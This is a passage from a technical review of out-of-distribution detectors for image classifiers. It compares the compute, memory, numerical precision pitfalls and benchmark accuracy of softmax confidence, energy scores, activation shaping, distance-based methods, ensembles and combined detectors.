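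Even if an exponential took as long as 20 multiply-adds, a thousand of them would add only 0.0005% to the network's work. Each extra class adds one exponential but also 2,048 multiply-adds in the last layer, so the exponentials would add only about 1% to that layer's work, however many classes there are.

A classifier finds the largest logit to predict a class, so MaxLogit requires no extra computation. If the classifier also outputs the probability of that class, MSP requires none either. The energy score then takes one logarithm and one subtraction, because it equals the largest logit minus log MSP.

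Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, also count one exponential per class for MSP and one additional logarithm for energy. They warn that computing these functions often requires large lookup tables, which take up storage and cause delays. Their own detector uses neither function, but it took exactly as long as MSP and energy on a graphics processor (GPU). The warning may matter more for small chips without dedicated hardware for exponentials.

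Careless use of software can add far more computation than either formula requires. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy* shows that the open-source library pytorch-ood calculates the energy score in a single line. But the library's standard prediction function first runs the network on the input, so an operator who has already classified an image and then calls this function repeats all four billion multiply-adds. A second function avoids the repetition by taking the existing logits. Both functions return the score with a minus sign, so a higher number means a less familiar input and the operator must reverse the threshold.

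### Memory

A 32-bit number takes up 4 bytes, so the 1,000 logits for one image take up 4 kB. In the same format, the image takes up about 600 kB and the 25 million weights of a ResNet-50 about 100 MB. A detector based on either score has to store only a single number, its threshold, between inputs.

The few kilobytes for the score should not raise peak memory use. The first layer of a ResNet-50 produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values, which take up 3.2 MB per image, and the software can release this memory long before it computes the logits.

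Measurements agree with this. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, used about twenty detection scores to correct distorted inputs, by searching for the rotation, scale and shear that made each input look most familiar. Peak memory during a forward pass (one run of the network) was identical for MSP, MaxLogit and energy on every dataset:

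| Data | Batch size | Network alone | With any of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 128 | 94.3 MB | 94.3 MB |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 128 | 94.3 MB | 94.3 MB |
| TU Berlin (sketches) | 128 | 225.2 MB | 226.2 MB |
| ModelNet10 (3D objects) | 16 | 287.8 MB | 289.4 MB |

The extra 1.6 MB on ModelNet10 likely comes from how the software allocates memory. The logits are too small to account for it, since they take up only 640 bytes for 16 objects and ten classes.

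An operator who wants to compare the scores later can store only the largest logit and the remainder R for each input, which are enough to compute MaxLogit, MSP and the energy score at temperature 1. These two numbers take up 8 bytes per input, or 8 MB for a million inputs. Storing all 1,000 logits for each input would take 4 GB.

Segmentation needs much more memory because every pixel has its own logits. With 19 classes, an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has about 40 million logits, which take up 160 MB at 32 bits each. Softmax confidence needs another 160 MB if the software stores the probability of every class before picking the largest, as does energy if the software stores all the exponentials before adding them up.

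The software can avoid this second array for both scores. It first finds the largest logit at each pixel, then goes through the classes one at a time and adds each exponential to a running sum. This requires only two maps of about 8 MB each, with one number per pixel.

Many segmentation networks also compute their logits on a coarser grid and then enlarge them. At a quarter of the resolution in each direction, the logits take up only 10 MB. Scoring the coarse grid and enlarging the score map takes even less time and memory, but it gives slightly different scores, because averaging two energy scores doesn't give the energy score of the averaged logits.

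### Measured times

The number of operations alone does not determine how long a score takes to compute, because a GPU performs many operations at once and also spends time starting each task and moving data. Four studies have timed the scores on real hardware.

Liu and Qin measured the average time per image on a Tesla T4, a GPU designed for running trained networks, but do not give the batch size. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 took 0.53 ms alone, with MSP and with energy. A DenseNet (a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) took 0.87 ms with MSP and 0.90 ms with energy.

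They also list 7.04 ms for both scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50, copied from an earlier paper, and 6.81 ms for their own detector. Their detector runs the same kind of network and then does additional work, so it must seem faster than MSP only because the test conditions differed. Times from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing detectors.

*A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) reports the time for each detector divided by the time for one forward pass. On four ImageNet networks, this ratio was 1.00 to 1.01 for MSP and 1.00 to 1.05 for energy. The researchers used an internal computing cluster and don't specify the GPU or batch size. They call the comparison a "naive benchmark" and expect that more efficient implementations exist.

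Lindner and colleagues timed the whole search for the best correction, which had a budget of 60 evaluations per input, rather than a single score. With energy, the search took 0.89 ms per image on MNIST and 35.84 ms per object on ModelNet10. These times are averages over 50 batches on an RTX 5080, a recent consumer GPU, with the batch sizes in the memory table.

The ten direct comparisons from these three studies are easier to read as ratios:

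| Study | Network and data | Time with MSP ÷ time with energy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Qin | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 |
| Liu and Qin | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 |
| Dadalto and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.00 |
| Dadalto and colleagues | BiT-S-101 (a larger ResNet), ImageNet | 1.00 |
| Dadalto and colleagues | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.99 |
| Dadalto and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.96 |
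| Lindner and colleagues | Small ResNet, MNIST | 0.99 |
| Lindner and colleagues | Small ResNet, EMNIST | 0.98 |
| Lindner and colleagues | BiLSTM, TU Berlin | 0.99 |
| Lindner and colleagues | PointNet++, ModelNet10 | 0.90 |

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues timed a ResNet-50 on batches of 200 ImageNet images, using one 24 GB GPU. They chose 200 because no detector ran out of memory at that size. They measured the time from when the network received the images to when the scores were ready, which excludes data loading. They averaged five runs after a dry run, to exclude one-off start-up time.

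The paper charts the times and lists MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct among the detectors that add little or no time to an ordinary forward pass. ReAct caps unusually large features before calculating an energy score, so the energy score alone should also add little time.

### Which differences are noise?

Most of the measured differences between MSP and energy are probably noise. The time needed to score a batch depends on the number of inputs and classes, not on the network that produced the logits, so a real difference should be about the same across networks when those numbers are fixed.

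The largest saving, 10% on ModelNet10, fails the check. It amounts to about 3.6 ms per object, or 57 ms per batch of 16. On MNIST, which also has ten classes and has batches eight times as large, MSP saved only about 1 ms per batch. The scores' arithmetic cannot explain this gap. Entropy also took 90% of energy's time on ModelNet10, even though it needs a logarithm for every class. The energy run was probably slow for an unrelated reason, which made the other detectors look fast by comparison.

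The 5% overhead for energy on ViT-B/16 is also doubtful. This transformer performs roughly six times as many multiply-adds as DenseNet-121, and both produce 1,000 logits. The score should therefore account for a smaller share of the total on the transformer, but the measured share was five times as large. If the energy formula took the 0.03 ms that Liu and Qin measured on DenseNet, that time should also have appeared on their ResNet-18, which has the same ten classes.

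On EMNIST, MaxLogit took 1.01 times as long as energy and MSP took 0.98 times as long, even though MaxLogit requires strictly less computation than MSP. So timing noise can evidently produce differences of about 3%.

However, energy was slower in seven of the ten comparisons and faster in none, which would be unusual if chance were the only cause. Energy may be slower because PyTorch, a widely used software framework, normally calculates softmax in one GPU operation but the log of a sum of exponentials in several short ones. Starting each operation takes a few millionths of a second, but this happens once per batch, so the delay would matter only for very fast networks with small batches. Even if the full 0.03 ms difference on DenseNet were real, it would add only 30 seconds of GPU time per million images.

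A direct test would calculate each score thousands of times from a stored batch of logits, without running the network. The timer must stop only after the GPU has finished, because the program otherwise continues as soon as it has submitted the work. None of the four studies timed the scores this way.

### Exponentials that are too large

Many networks run with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The most common 16-bit format, half precision, can't represent numbers above 65,504. The CIFAR-10 image in the example by Liu and colleagues has an energy score of 11.19, so the exponentials of its logits add up to exp(11.19), or about 72,400. A program that calculates this sum directly in half precision gets infinity.

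The energy score is then infinite, and a detector accepts the input at any threshold. This is correct for the CIFAR-10 image, but an OOD input with equally large logits would also pass. If the largest exponential overflows too, MSP becomes infinity divided by infinity, which computers record as "not a number". Checking whether this value is above or below a threshold always returns false. A program that flags inputs scoring below the threshold would therefore accept the image, while one that accepts only inputs scoring at or above the threshold would flag it.

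Subtracting the largest logit first prevents overflow in both scores. The subtraction leaves softmax unchanged, and, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains, no exponential can then exceed 1. With 1,000 classes, the sum is at most 1,000, far below the limit. For energy, the program adds the largest logit back at the end. Some exponentials may round to zero, but they would have added almost nothing to the sum.

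*Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses the rounding errors of this method and confirms that it avoids overflow. Standard functions for the log of a sum of exponentials apply the subtraction automatically. Liu and colleagues use such a function, as does pytorch-ood. Overflow is mainly a risk in code that follows the textbook formula literally.

The same analysis recommends calculating softmax by dividing exponentials, rather than by subtracting the log of their sum from the logit and exponentiating the result. The second method would calculate MSP from the energy score, as exp(largest logit − energy score). Between 8 and 16, half-precision numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can shift an energy score by up to 0.0039 and change the resulting MSP by up to about 0.4%. For confident predictions, this error can be larger than the difference between MSP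 and 1. Calculating energy from MSP or R is therefore safer than calculating either from energy.

### When softmax confidence rounds to 1

Subtracting the largest logit prevents overflow, but inputs whose MSP rounds to exactly 1 still tie. After the subtraction, MSP is 1/(1 + z), where z is the sum of the exponentials for all classes except the predicted one.

How small z must be for a tie depends on the number format. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) gives the relative rounding error of half precision as 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Any smaller z disappears when the computer adds it to 1. With only one competing class, this happens once its logit is more than 7.6 below the largest. The table compares half precision with 32-bit numbers and with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range at lower accuracy:

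| Format | Exponential overflows if the logit exceeds | MSP becomes exactly 1 if the gap exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 88.7 | 16.6 |
| Half precision | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| bfloat16 | 88.7 | 5.5 |

A gap of 5.5 corresponds to an MSP of only about 0.996, so bfloat16 can give very many confident predictions the same score.

Two inputs with the logits (10, 1, −2) and (10, −1, −2) have MSPs of 0.99987 and 0.99998, so the second should rank higher, but in half precision both MSPs round to 1. Their values of z, 0.00013 and 0.000023, remain distinct in half precision. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they space numbers much more finely near 0 than near 1.

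A detector can therefore avoid most ties by never adding the 1 directly. It sums the exponentials of the differences for all classes except the predicted one to get z, then calculates R with a special function for log(1 + z). *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* notes that such functions remain accurate when z is small. Ranking inputs by −R gives the same order as exact MSP. The detector could also rank by −z and skip the logarithm, because R always rises with z.

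This also helps scores such as SIRC, which multiplies by 1 − MSP. Calculating that factor as z/(1 + z) keeps it above zero, so the feature score can still lower the input's ranking.

If the network runs in half precision, the logits contain rounding errors, but rounding the final logits has little effect on this ranking. It changes each logit between 8 and 16 by at most 0.0039, and the limit is lower for smaller logits. Two such errors can change z by at most about 0.8%, whereas z differs by a factor of more than five in the example. Errors from earlier layers may be larger, and no score formula can remove them.

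Energy scores do not cluster at a maximum in this way, but rounding can still erase small differences between them. In half precision, energy scores of 11.188 and 11.190 round to the same value, and bfloat16 stores values between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625.

Ties at 1 hardly affect FPR95 unless they are extremely common. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs usually lies well below 1, so the order of the most confident inputs does not matter. But if more than 95% of ID inputs had an MSP of exactly 1, the threshold would be 1 and the detector would accept every OOD input whose MSP also rounds to 1.

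AUROC is more sensitive because it depends on every pair of ID and OOD inputs. Suppose 60% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs have an MSP of exactly 1. Then 12% of all pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half correct. If R would rank 80% of those pairs correctly, rounding lowers the AUROC by 0.12 × (80% − 50%), or 3.6 percentage points. The ties also matter to an operator who wants a strict threshold, because no threshold can accept only the most familiar half of ID inputs when 60% of them score exactly 1.

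Low precision can also make the sum itself inaccurate. Suppose the largest of 1,000 logits is 10 and the other 999 are all 2. Subtracting the largest logit from each of the others gives −8, whose exponential is 0.00034. Together, these 999 exponentials add 0.335 to the sum, so MSP should be 0.749. But if a program starts with the 1 for the predicted class and adds the others one at a time in half precision, each addition rounds back to 1. MSP is then 1, and the energy score is too low by 0.289.

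Summing in 32 bits avoids this error, and GPU libraries commonly do so even when the logits are stored in 16 bits. Custom code can do the same by converting the logits to 32 bits before calculating either score, which takes 4 kB of memory per input for a model with 1,000 classes. Using R instead of MSP also avoids the ties that remain in 32-bit arithmetic.

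## What do more elaborate detectors gain, and what do they cost?

More elaborate detectors can make far fewer errors than softmax confidence or plain energy, but the slower ones are not consistently more accurate. Some of the largest gains come from a few minutes of extra training or small changes to the features before the last layer, neither of which adds much time per image. Detectors that run the network several times or store training data help on some networks and do worse than plain energy on others.

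### Training the energy score

Liu and colleagues also used energy as a training target. They took an ordinary classifier and trained it for ten more rounds on ID images together with unlabelled outliers. With S for the energy score, the loss for CIFAR-10 was

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × [average of max(0, 23 − S)² over ID images + average of max(0, S − 5)² over outliers].

An ID image adds to the bracket only if its score is below 23, and an outlier only if its score is above 5. The CIFAR-10 image from the 2020 example, with a score of 11.19, would add (23 − 11.19)², or 139.5. An outlier with a score of 7.11, the same as the house number's, would add (7.11 − 5)², or 4.5.

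The paper's main text swaps the two limits, and the values used here come from its appendix. With the swapped limits, the loss would penalise ID images only for scores below 5 and outliers only for scores above 23. Both groups could then score anywhere between 5 and 23 without penalty, so no gap would form between them.

Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin for the difference between ID and outlier scores. The difference stabilized but the scores themselves did not, probably because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither cross-entropy nor the difference. Using two fixed limits, one for ID scores and one for outlier scores, keeps the scores from drifting in this way.

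They compared energy fine-tuning with outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly on outliers. Both methods used the same outliers and training settings. The average FPR95 values over six OOD sets were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, energy | 33.01% | 73.60% | 13.83% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% | 4.03% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32% | 47.55% | 2.45% |

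The extra training took about six minutes on one GPU, and the time per image is the same as for plain energy. The classification error fell from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. However, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once. More than half of the advantage over outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 came from house numbers, where FPR95 was 65.91% with outlier exposure and 28.97% with energy fine-tuning. The average advantage was 10.55 points across all six sets, but 5.3 points across the other five.

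The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of images from the web. Liu and colleagues removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. But CIFAR was drawn from the same collection, and few operators have outliers that match their own data so closely.

Zhang and colleagues did not include energy fine-tuning in OpenOOD v1.5, but they tested outlier exposure with outliers from classes that appear in none of the test sets. The table compares its AUROC with that of MSP on an ordinary network. It also includes MSP with LogitNorm, which needs no outliers:

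| Training data | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% | 96.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% | 81.53% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% | 93.04% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test images resemble the outliers. The CIFAR outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets, and near-OOD detection improved most on CIFAR-100. For far-OOD images, LogitNorm did at least as well in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test on the full ImageNet because they could not easily find outliers that did not overlap with the test images. The large gains of 2020 may therefore not carry over to a classifier with many classes. Energy fine-tuning in particular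 still needs such a test.

### Reshaping the features

Activation shaping changes an image's features just before the last layer and then computes the energy score from the new logits. If the classifier still takes its prediction from the original features, its accuracy stays the same. This requires running the last layer twice, which adds about 0.05% to a ResNet-50's computation.

**ReAct** caps large features at a threshold set from ID data. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces the features 9 and 0 in the two-feature network from the first section. Its logits are 13.5 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 9 for horse, and its energy score is 13.51, far above the cat photograph's 4.17. With a cap of 2.5, the features become 2.5 and 0, and the energy score falls to 4.06. The cat photograph's features, 2 and 1, are below the cap, so its score stays at 4.17 and is now higher than the unfamiliar image's.

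**ASH** sets the smallest features of each image, for example the lowest 90%, to zero and changes the rest. One variant multiplies the remaining features by exp(A/B), where A is the sum of all the original features and B is the sum of those that remain. **SCALE** multiplies every feature by this factor and sets none to zero.

The factor is larger when activity is spread more evenly across the features. Suppose the features of two images each add up to 10. If the largest tenth of the features add up to 5 in the first image, its factor is exp(2), or 7.4. If they add up to 8 in the second, its factor is exp(1.25), or 3.5. SCALE therefore helps if familiar images activate many features and unfamiliar ones activate only a few, and it does harm if the opposite is true.

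This example also shows why these methods use energy rather than softmax confidence. Suppose the two largest logits are 10 and 5 for both images, and the last layer has no bias terms. After scaling, they are 73.9 and 36.9 for the first image and 34.9 and 17.5 for the second. Both gaps are so large that MSP rounds to exactly 1 for both images in 32-bit arithmetic, while the energy scores still differ, at 73.9 and 34.9.

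On ImageNet, shaping gave some of the best results in OpenOOD v1.5, but on CIFAR-10 it made detection worse. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, ReAct | Near-OOD, ASH | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, ReAct | Far-OOD, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58% | 87.11% | 75.27% | 91.21% | 90.42% | 78.49% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50% | 81.87% | 82.38% | 90.86% | 92.31% | 93.90% |
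| ImageNet-1K | 75.89% | 77.38% | 78.17% | 89.47% | 93.67% | 95.74% |

Zhang and colleagues obtained their best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.16%, by applying ASH to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix's distorted images. This training raised ASH's score by 3.99 points and MSP's by 1.47.

These results depend heavily on the network. Gursoy and Mansard tested shaping on four ImageNet classifiers, and the AUROCs, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, were:

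| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.68% | 85.52% | 86.96% | 88.94% |
| RegNet | 92.09% | 83.62% | 76.43% | 91.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.70% | 77.48% | 52.38% | 66.97% |
| Swin-T | 77.27% | 81.93% | 45.55% | 70.66% |

ASH was close to chance on both transformers, probably because their final features can be negative, so setting the smallest values to zero can remove large negative values as well as weak activity. ReAct did better than energy on the transformers, but MSP was still better than ReAct on ViT-B/16, at 79.78%. All three methods also did worse than plain energy on RegNet, which is convolutional, so a gain on one convolutional network may not carry over to another.

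### Distance to the decision boundaries

fDBD, the detector from Liu and Qin, measures how far an image's features would have to move before the classifier changed its answer. For each class other than the predicted one, it divides the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. It averages the results over the classes, then divides by the distance between the image's features and the average training features. A higher score means a more familiar image.

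For the cat photograph, the logit gaps are 2 to dog and 3 to horse, and the weight differences have lengths 1 and 2.06. Dividing each gap by the corresponding length gives distances of 2 and 1.46, which average 1.73. The airplane's features are half the cat's, so its average distance is also half, at 0.86. If the average training features were zero, the last division would give both images a score of 0.77. The fDBD score can thus depend mainly on the direction of the features and not on their overall size, which strongly affects energy.

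The final division raised the AUROC from 86.79% to 92.12% on ImageNet with textures as OOD images. The distance from the average training features was a poor score by itself, with AUROCs between 41.92% and 58.95% on four OOD sets.

The distances are quick to compute because the classifier has already calculated the logits, and the lengths of the weight differences never change. With 1,000 classes, a table of these lengths takes about 4 MB at 32 bits. The formula gives a lower bound on the true distance, with a relative error below 1.5%. Finding the distance by repeated optimisation took 992.2 ms per image, while running the network took 0.53 ms with or without the formula.

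fDBD also works with activation shaping. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, its average FPR95 fell from 51.19% to 30.39% with ReAct, 24.44% with ASH and 20.85% with SCALE. Liu and Qin report that energy with SCALE did about as well, so most of the benefit at that level seems to come from the shaping.

### Detectors that add computation

Liu and Qin put fDBD beside several slower detectors. They timed a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 on a Tesla T4 GPU. The table also gives error rates for an ImageNet ResNet-50, most of which they took from earlier work. Both FPR95 columns are averages over four OOD sets:

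| Detector | Time per image, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.53 ms | 60.78% | 66.95% |
| Energy | 0.53 ms | 44.88% | 58.41% |
| fDBD | 0.53 ms | 31.09% | 51.19% |
| ViM | 0.70 ms | 32.24% | 62.91% |
| ODIN | 1.34 ms | 42.72% | 56.48% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.95 ms | 33.66% | 53.97% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.83 ms | 36.35% | 87.43% |

fDBD had the lowest error rate on both datasets and added no measurable time. These results come from its own developers, though, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gursoy and Mansard included fDBD in their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the extra time for nearest neighbours amounts to about 24 minutes of GPU time per million images, and for Mahalanobis distance to about 38 minutes.

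**ODIN**, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, combines a high softmax temperature with a small change to the image. It runs the network forward and then backward to find how each pixel affects the top probability. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability, runs the network again and uses the new top probability as the score. The change tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The backward pass also takes extra memory, because it needs the stored outputs of the network's intermediate layers.

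ODIN has a small advantage over energy in the table, but energy did better in other tests. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 35.71% for ODIN and 33.01% for energy. In OpenOOD v1.5, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 4.71 points lower than energy's for near-OOD images and 3.25 points lower for far-OOD images.

**Mahalanobis distance** compares an image's features with the average features of each class. It divides the difference in each direction by the usual spread of the training features in that direction, so a difference counts for more where the features vary little. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class average. The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption statistically in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rejected it.

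The detector can do very well on one kind of image and badly on another. In the 2020 experiment on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 21.23% on LSUN-Resize, against 79.47% for energy, but 91.18% on LSUN-Crop, against 35.32% for energy. On LSUN-Resize, it may have been responding to the artefacts that led OpenOOD v1.5 to exclude resized images.

A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of all training features. This resembles a likelihood ratio, since it distinguishes images that are close to a particular class from those that are only typical of images in general. On ImageNet-1K, it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 55.44% to 76.99%, slightly above MSP's 76.02%.

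For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the class averages and a single matrix describing the spread contain about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 MB. Calculating the distance takes about 4.2 billion multiply-adds, as many as running the network itself, if the software multiplies by the full matrix separately for every class, but only about 6 million if it transforms the features once and then measures ordinary distances.

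ViM combines energy with the residual, the part of an image's feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. It multiplies the size of the residual by a constant and subtracts the result from the energy score, so a large residual makes the image look less familiar.

With 2,048 features and 1,000 main directions, finding the residual takes about 2.1 million multiply-adds, about as many as the last layer. ViM therefore adds little computation in principle. Its accuracy depends on whether unfamiliar images have large residuals. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ViM's FPR95 was 14.88% on textures, compared with 53.72% for energy, but 71.85% on plants and animals, compared with 55.72% for energy. ViM did better on the two transformers that Gursoy and Mansard tested, where its average AUROCs of 84.93% and 84.22% were higher than those of both MSP and energy.

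### Nearest neighbours and their memory

The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. Sun and colleagues pass all training images through the network once and store each image's feature vector, scaled to length 1. For a new image, they scale its feature vector the same way, calculate its distance to every stored vector and sort the distances. The score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

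The nearest-neighbour method needs scaling because it did not work well on the original features of an ordinary classifier, but scaling also discards information. In the two-feature network, the airplane's features are exactly half the cat's, so the two images are identical after scaling and nearest neighbours can't separate them, although energy can.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 38.02% for energy. The nearest-neighbour figure fell to 11.07% when they retrained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. In OpenOOD v1.5, nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD AUROC of all post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, at 90.64%, but on ImageNet-1K they reached 71.10%, below both MSP and energy.

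The stored features are the main cost. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each, so at 4 bytes per number the collection takes up

1,280,000 × 2,048 × 4 bytes ≈ 10.5 GB,

about a hundred times as much as the network's weights. Gursoy and Mansard give a range of 3.9 to 15.5 GB for their four networks, which produce different numbers of features. Comparing an image with every stored vector takes about 2.6 billion multiply-adds, nearly two thirds of the work of the ResNet-50 itself.

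Storing the numbers in 16 bits, as Lindner and colleagues generally do, halves the memory to about 5.2 GB. Keeping only a random 1% of the training images cuts both memory and computation to a hundredth. In the ImageNet figures that Liu and Qin reproduce, this raised FPR95 only from 53.97% to 54.32% and reduced the time per image from 10.31 ms to 7.04 ms, the same as for MSP. The full search used k = 1,000, and the 1% sample used k = 10.

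Approximate search mainly saves time. It sorts the stored vectors into groups in advance and compares a new image only with the closest groups, so it can miss a true neighbour. It saves memory only if it also compresses the vectors. Compressed to 64 bytes each, the vectors for the whole ImageNet collection would take up 82 MB. Sun and colleagues point out that such methods can search billions of images in milliseconds, but the index they used in their experiments compares every vector. Lindner and colleagues got no speed-up from the same software on MNIST, where the collection is small enough for a GPU to search directly.

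### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. The networks should disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so an operator can average their probabilities and measure the uncertainty of the result. Training time, memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of networks. Five ResNet-50s take five times as long to train as one, hold about 500 MB of weights and perform about 20 billion multiply-adds per image. Running them on separate GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

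The extra work does not guarantee better detection. On the driving scenes that Zhang, Huang and Cao used, the ensemble's AUROC was slightly lower than the energy score's.

A Laplace approximation that varies only the last layer takes less computation. It estimates how uncertain the trained weights are, draws several random versions of the last layer and runs each on the same features. In Lindner and colleagues' tests, this method took 39% to 71% longer than the energy score. They ran the versions one after another and expect that running them in parallel would be faster.

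### Why measured costs disagree

Studies differ widely on how slow some detectors are. The table gives each detector's time divided by that of energy in three studies. The H100 figures exclude one-off preparation:

| Detector | Liu and Qin, Tesla T4 | Lindner and colleagues, RTX 5080 | Gursoy and Mansard, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | not tested | 0.92–1.15 | 1.51 |
| GEN | not tested | 0.92–1.01 | 3.15 |
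| ViM | 1.32 | 0.99–1.04 | 1.47 |
| ODIN | 2.53 | not tested | 1.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.34 | 1.03–1.40 | not tested |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.68 | 1.04–1.26 | 14.0 |

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues list ASH among the detectors that can increase inference time by orders of magnitude, but they don't explain why. In Lindner and colleagues' June 2026 measurements, ASH took between 8% less and 15% more time than the energy score. The choice of network can't explain the difference, because Lindner and colleagues used small networks, on which a detector's extra time should be more noticeable. ASH also needs only one pass through the network, and choosing which features to keep takes a tiny fraction of the computation in a ResNet-50. Its slowness in OpenOOD v1.5 therefore probably comes from the software or the way it ran on the GPU.

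GEN, a form of entropy that gives extra weight to small probabilities, also needs only the classifier's outputs. Gursoy and Mansard attribute its long run time to how their code processes each batch, and warn that the run times in their table are those of particular implementations.

The studies also timed different things. The H100 figures cover a whole CIFAR-10 benchmark run. ODIN takes only 1.45 times as long as energy in that run, although it runs the network forward twice and backward once, so much of the total must be work that all detectors share, such as loading images. Lindner and colleagues timed a search over rotated and resized versions of each input, which also adds shared work. They left out the original Mahalanobis detector's change to the image because it would have slowed the search.

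Some published times can't include all of the detector's computation. In the ImageNet figures that Liu and Qin reproduce, ODIN takes 7.05 ms and MSP 7.04 ms, but full ODIN also requires a backward pass, which takes far longer than 0.01 ms on a ResNet-50.

### Combining several signals

TriScore, which Gursoy and Mansard published in October 2026, combines three signals from one classifier. For all three, a higher value means a less familiar image:

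- **Energy** is minus the energy score after subtracting each class's average logit over ID images.
- **Boundary fragility** compares the lead of the largest logit over the average of the next four with how quickly a change in the features would reduce that lead. If only linear steps follow those features, this is nearly the distance to a decision boundary that fDBD measures.
- **Inconsistency** measures how much the softmax probabilities change when the detector mirrors the image or crops it to 90% of its size.

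The detector measures each signal in standard deviations from its average on up to 5,000 ID images. It then gives more weight to any signal that exceeds a high percentile of its ID values. Suppose the percentiles are 1.3 for energy and 0.5 for the other two signals, and an image has values of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Energy exceeds its percentile by 1.7, so it gets exp(1.7/0.6), or about 17, times the weight of each other signal. The combined score is 2.74, compared with 1.33 for a plain average.

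TriScore needs three forward passes, one for each version of the image, and three short backward passes through the end of the network. It stores only the average logits and a few constants. Gursoy and Mansard suggest leaving out the inconsistency signal to save time, but this should save very little because boundary fragility uses the same three versions of the image.

They tested the detector on ordinary OOD images and on adversarial ones, which are ImageNet photographs with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. The AUROCs below are averages over their four ImageNet networks, and the times are for the CIFAR-10 run on the H100, without preparation:

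| Detector | AUROC, ordinary OOD | AUROC, adversarial | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.3% | 59.9% | 25.6 s |
| Energy | 80.7% | 61.0% | 26.9 s |
| GEN | 86.2% | 63.3% | 84.8 s |
| CADRef | 87.1% | 59.3% | 25.5 s |
| ViM | 85.4% | 58.8% | 39.5 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.5% | 57.8% | 375.9 s |
| TriScore | 82.7% | 65.8% | 62.1 s |

On ordinary OOD images, TriScore was only 0.4 points better than MSP, which needs a single pass. The best detector was CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class. CADRef needs the training data during preparation, but scoring images afterwards took no longer than with energy. GEN, which uses only the classifier's outputs, came second and beat both MSP and energy on all four networks.

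TriScore has an advantage on adversarial images, where its average AUROC was the highest of the single detectors on every network. An AUROC of 65.8% is still low, and the attacks in this test targeted only the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who also targets the detector.

Combining existing detectors can do as well. Ranking images separately by GEN, nearest neighbours and MSP and then merging the rankings gave an average AUROC of 66.8% on adversarial images, but this combination has to store and search the full set of training features.

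## What else decides whether a detector is usable in deployment?

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still be unusable in deployment. If unfamiliar inputs are rare enough, nearly all alarms are false, whichever score the detector uses. Its threshold must also be recalibrated when the model changes. An operator who receives only the model's probabilities cannot compute the energy score.

### Setting the threshold

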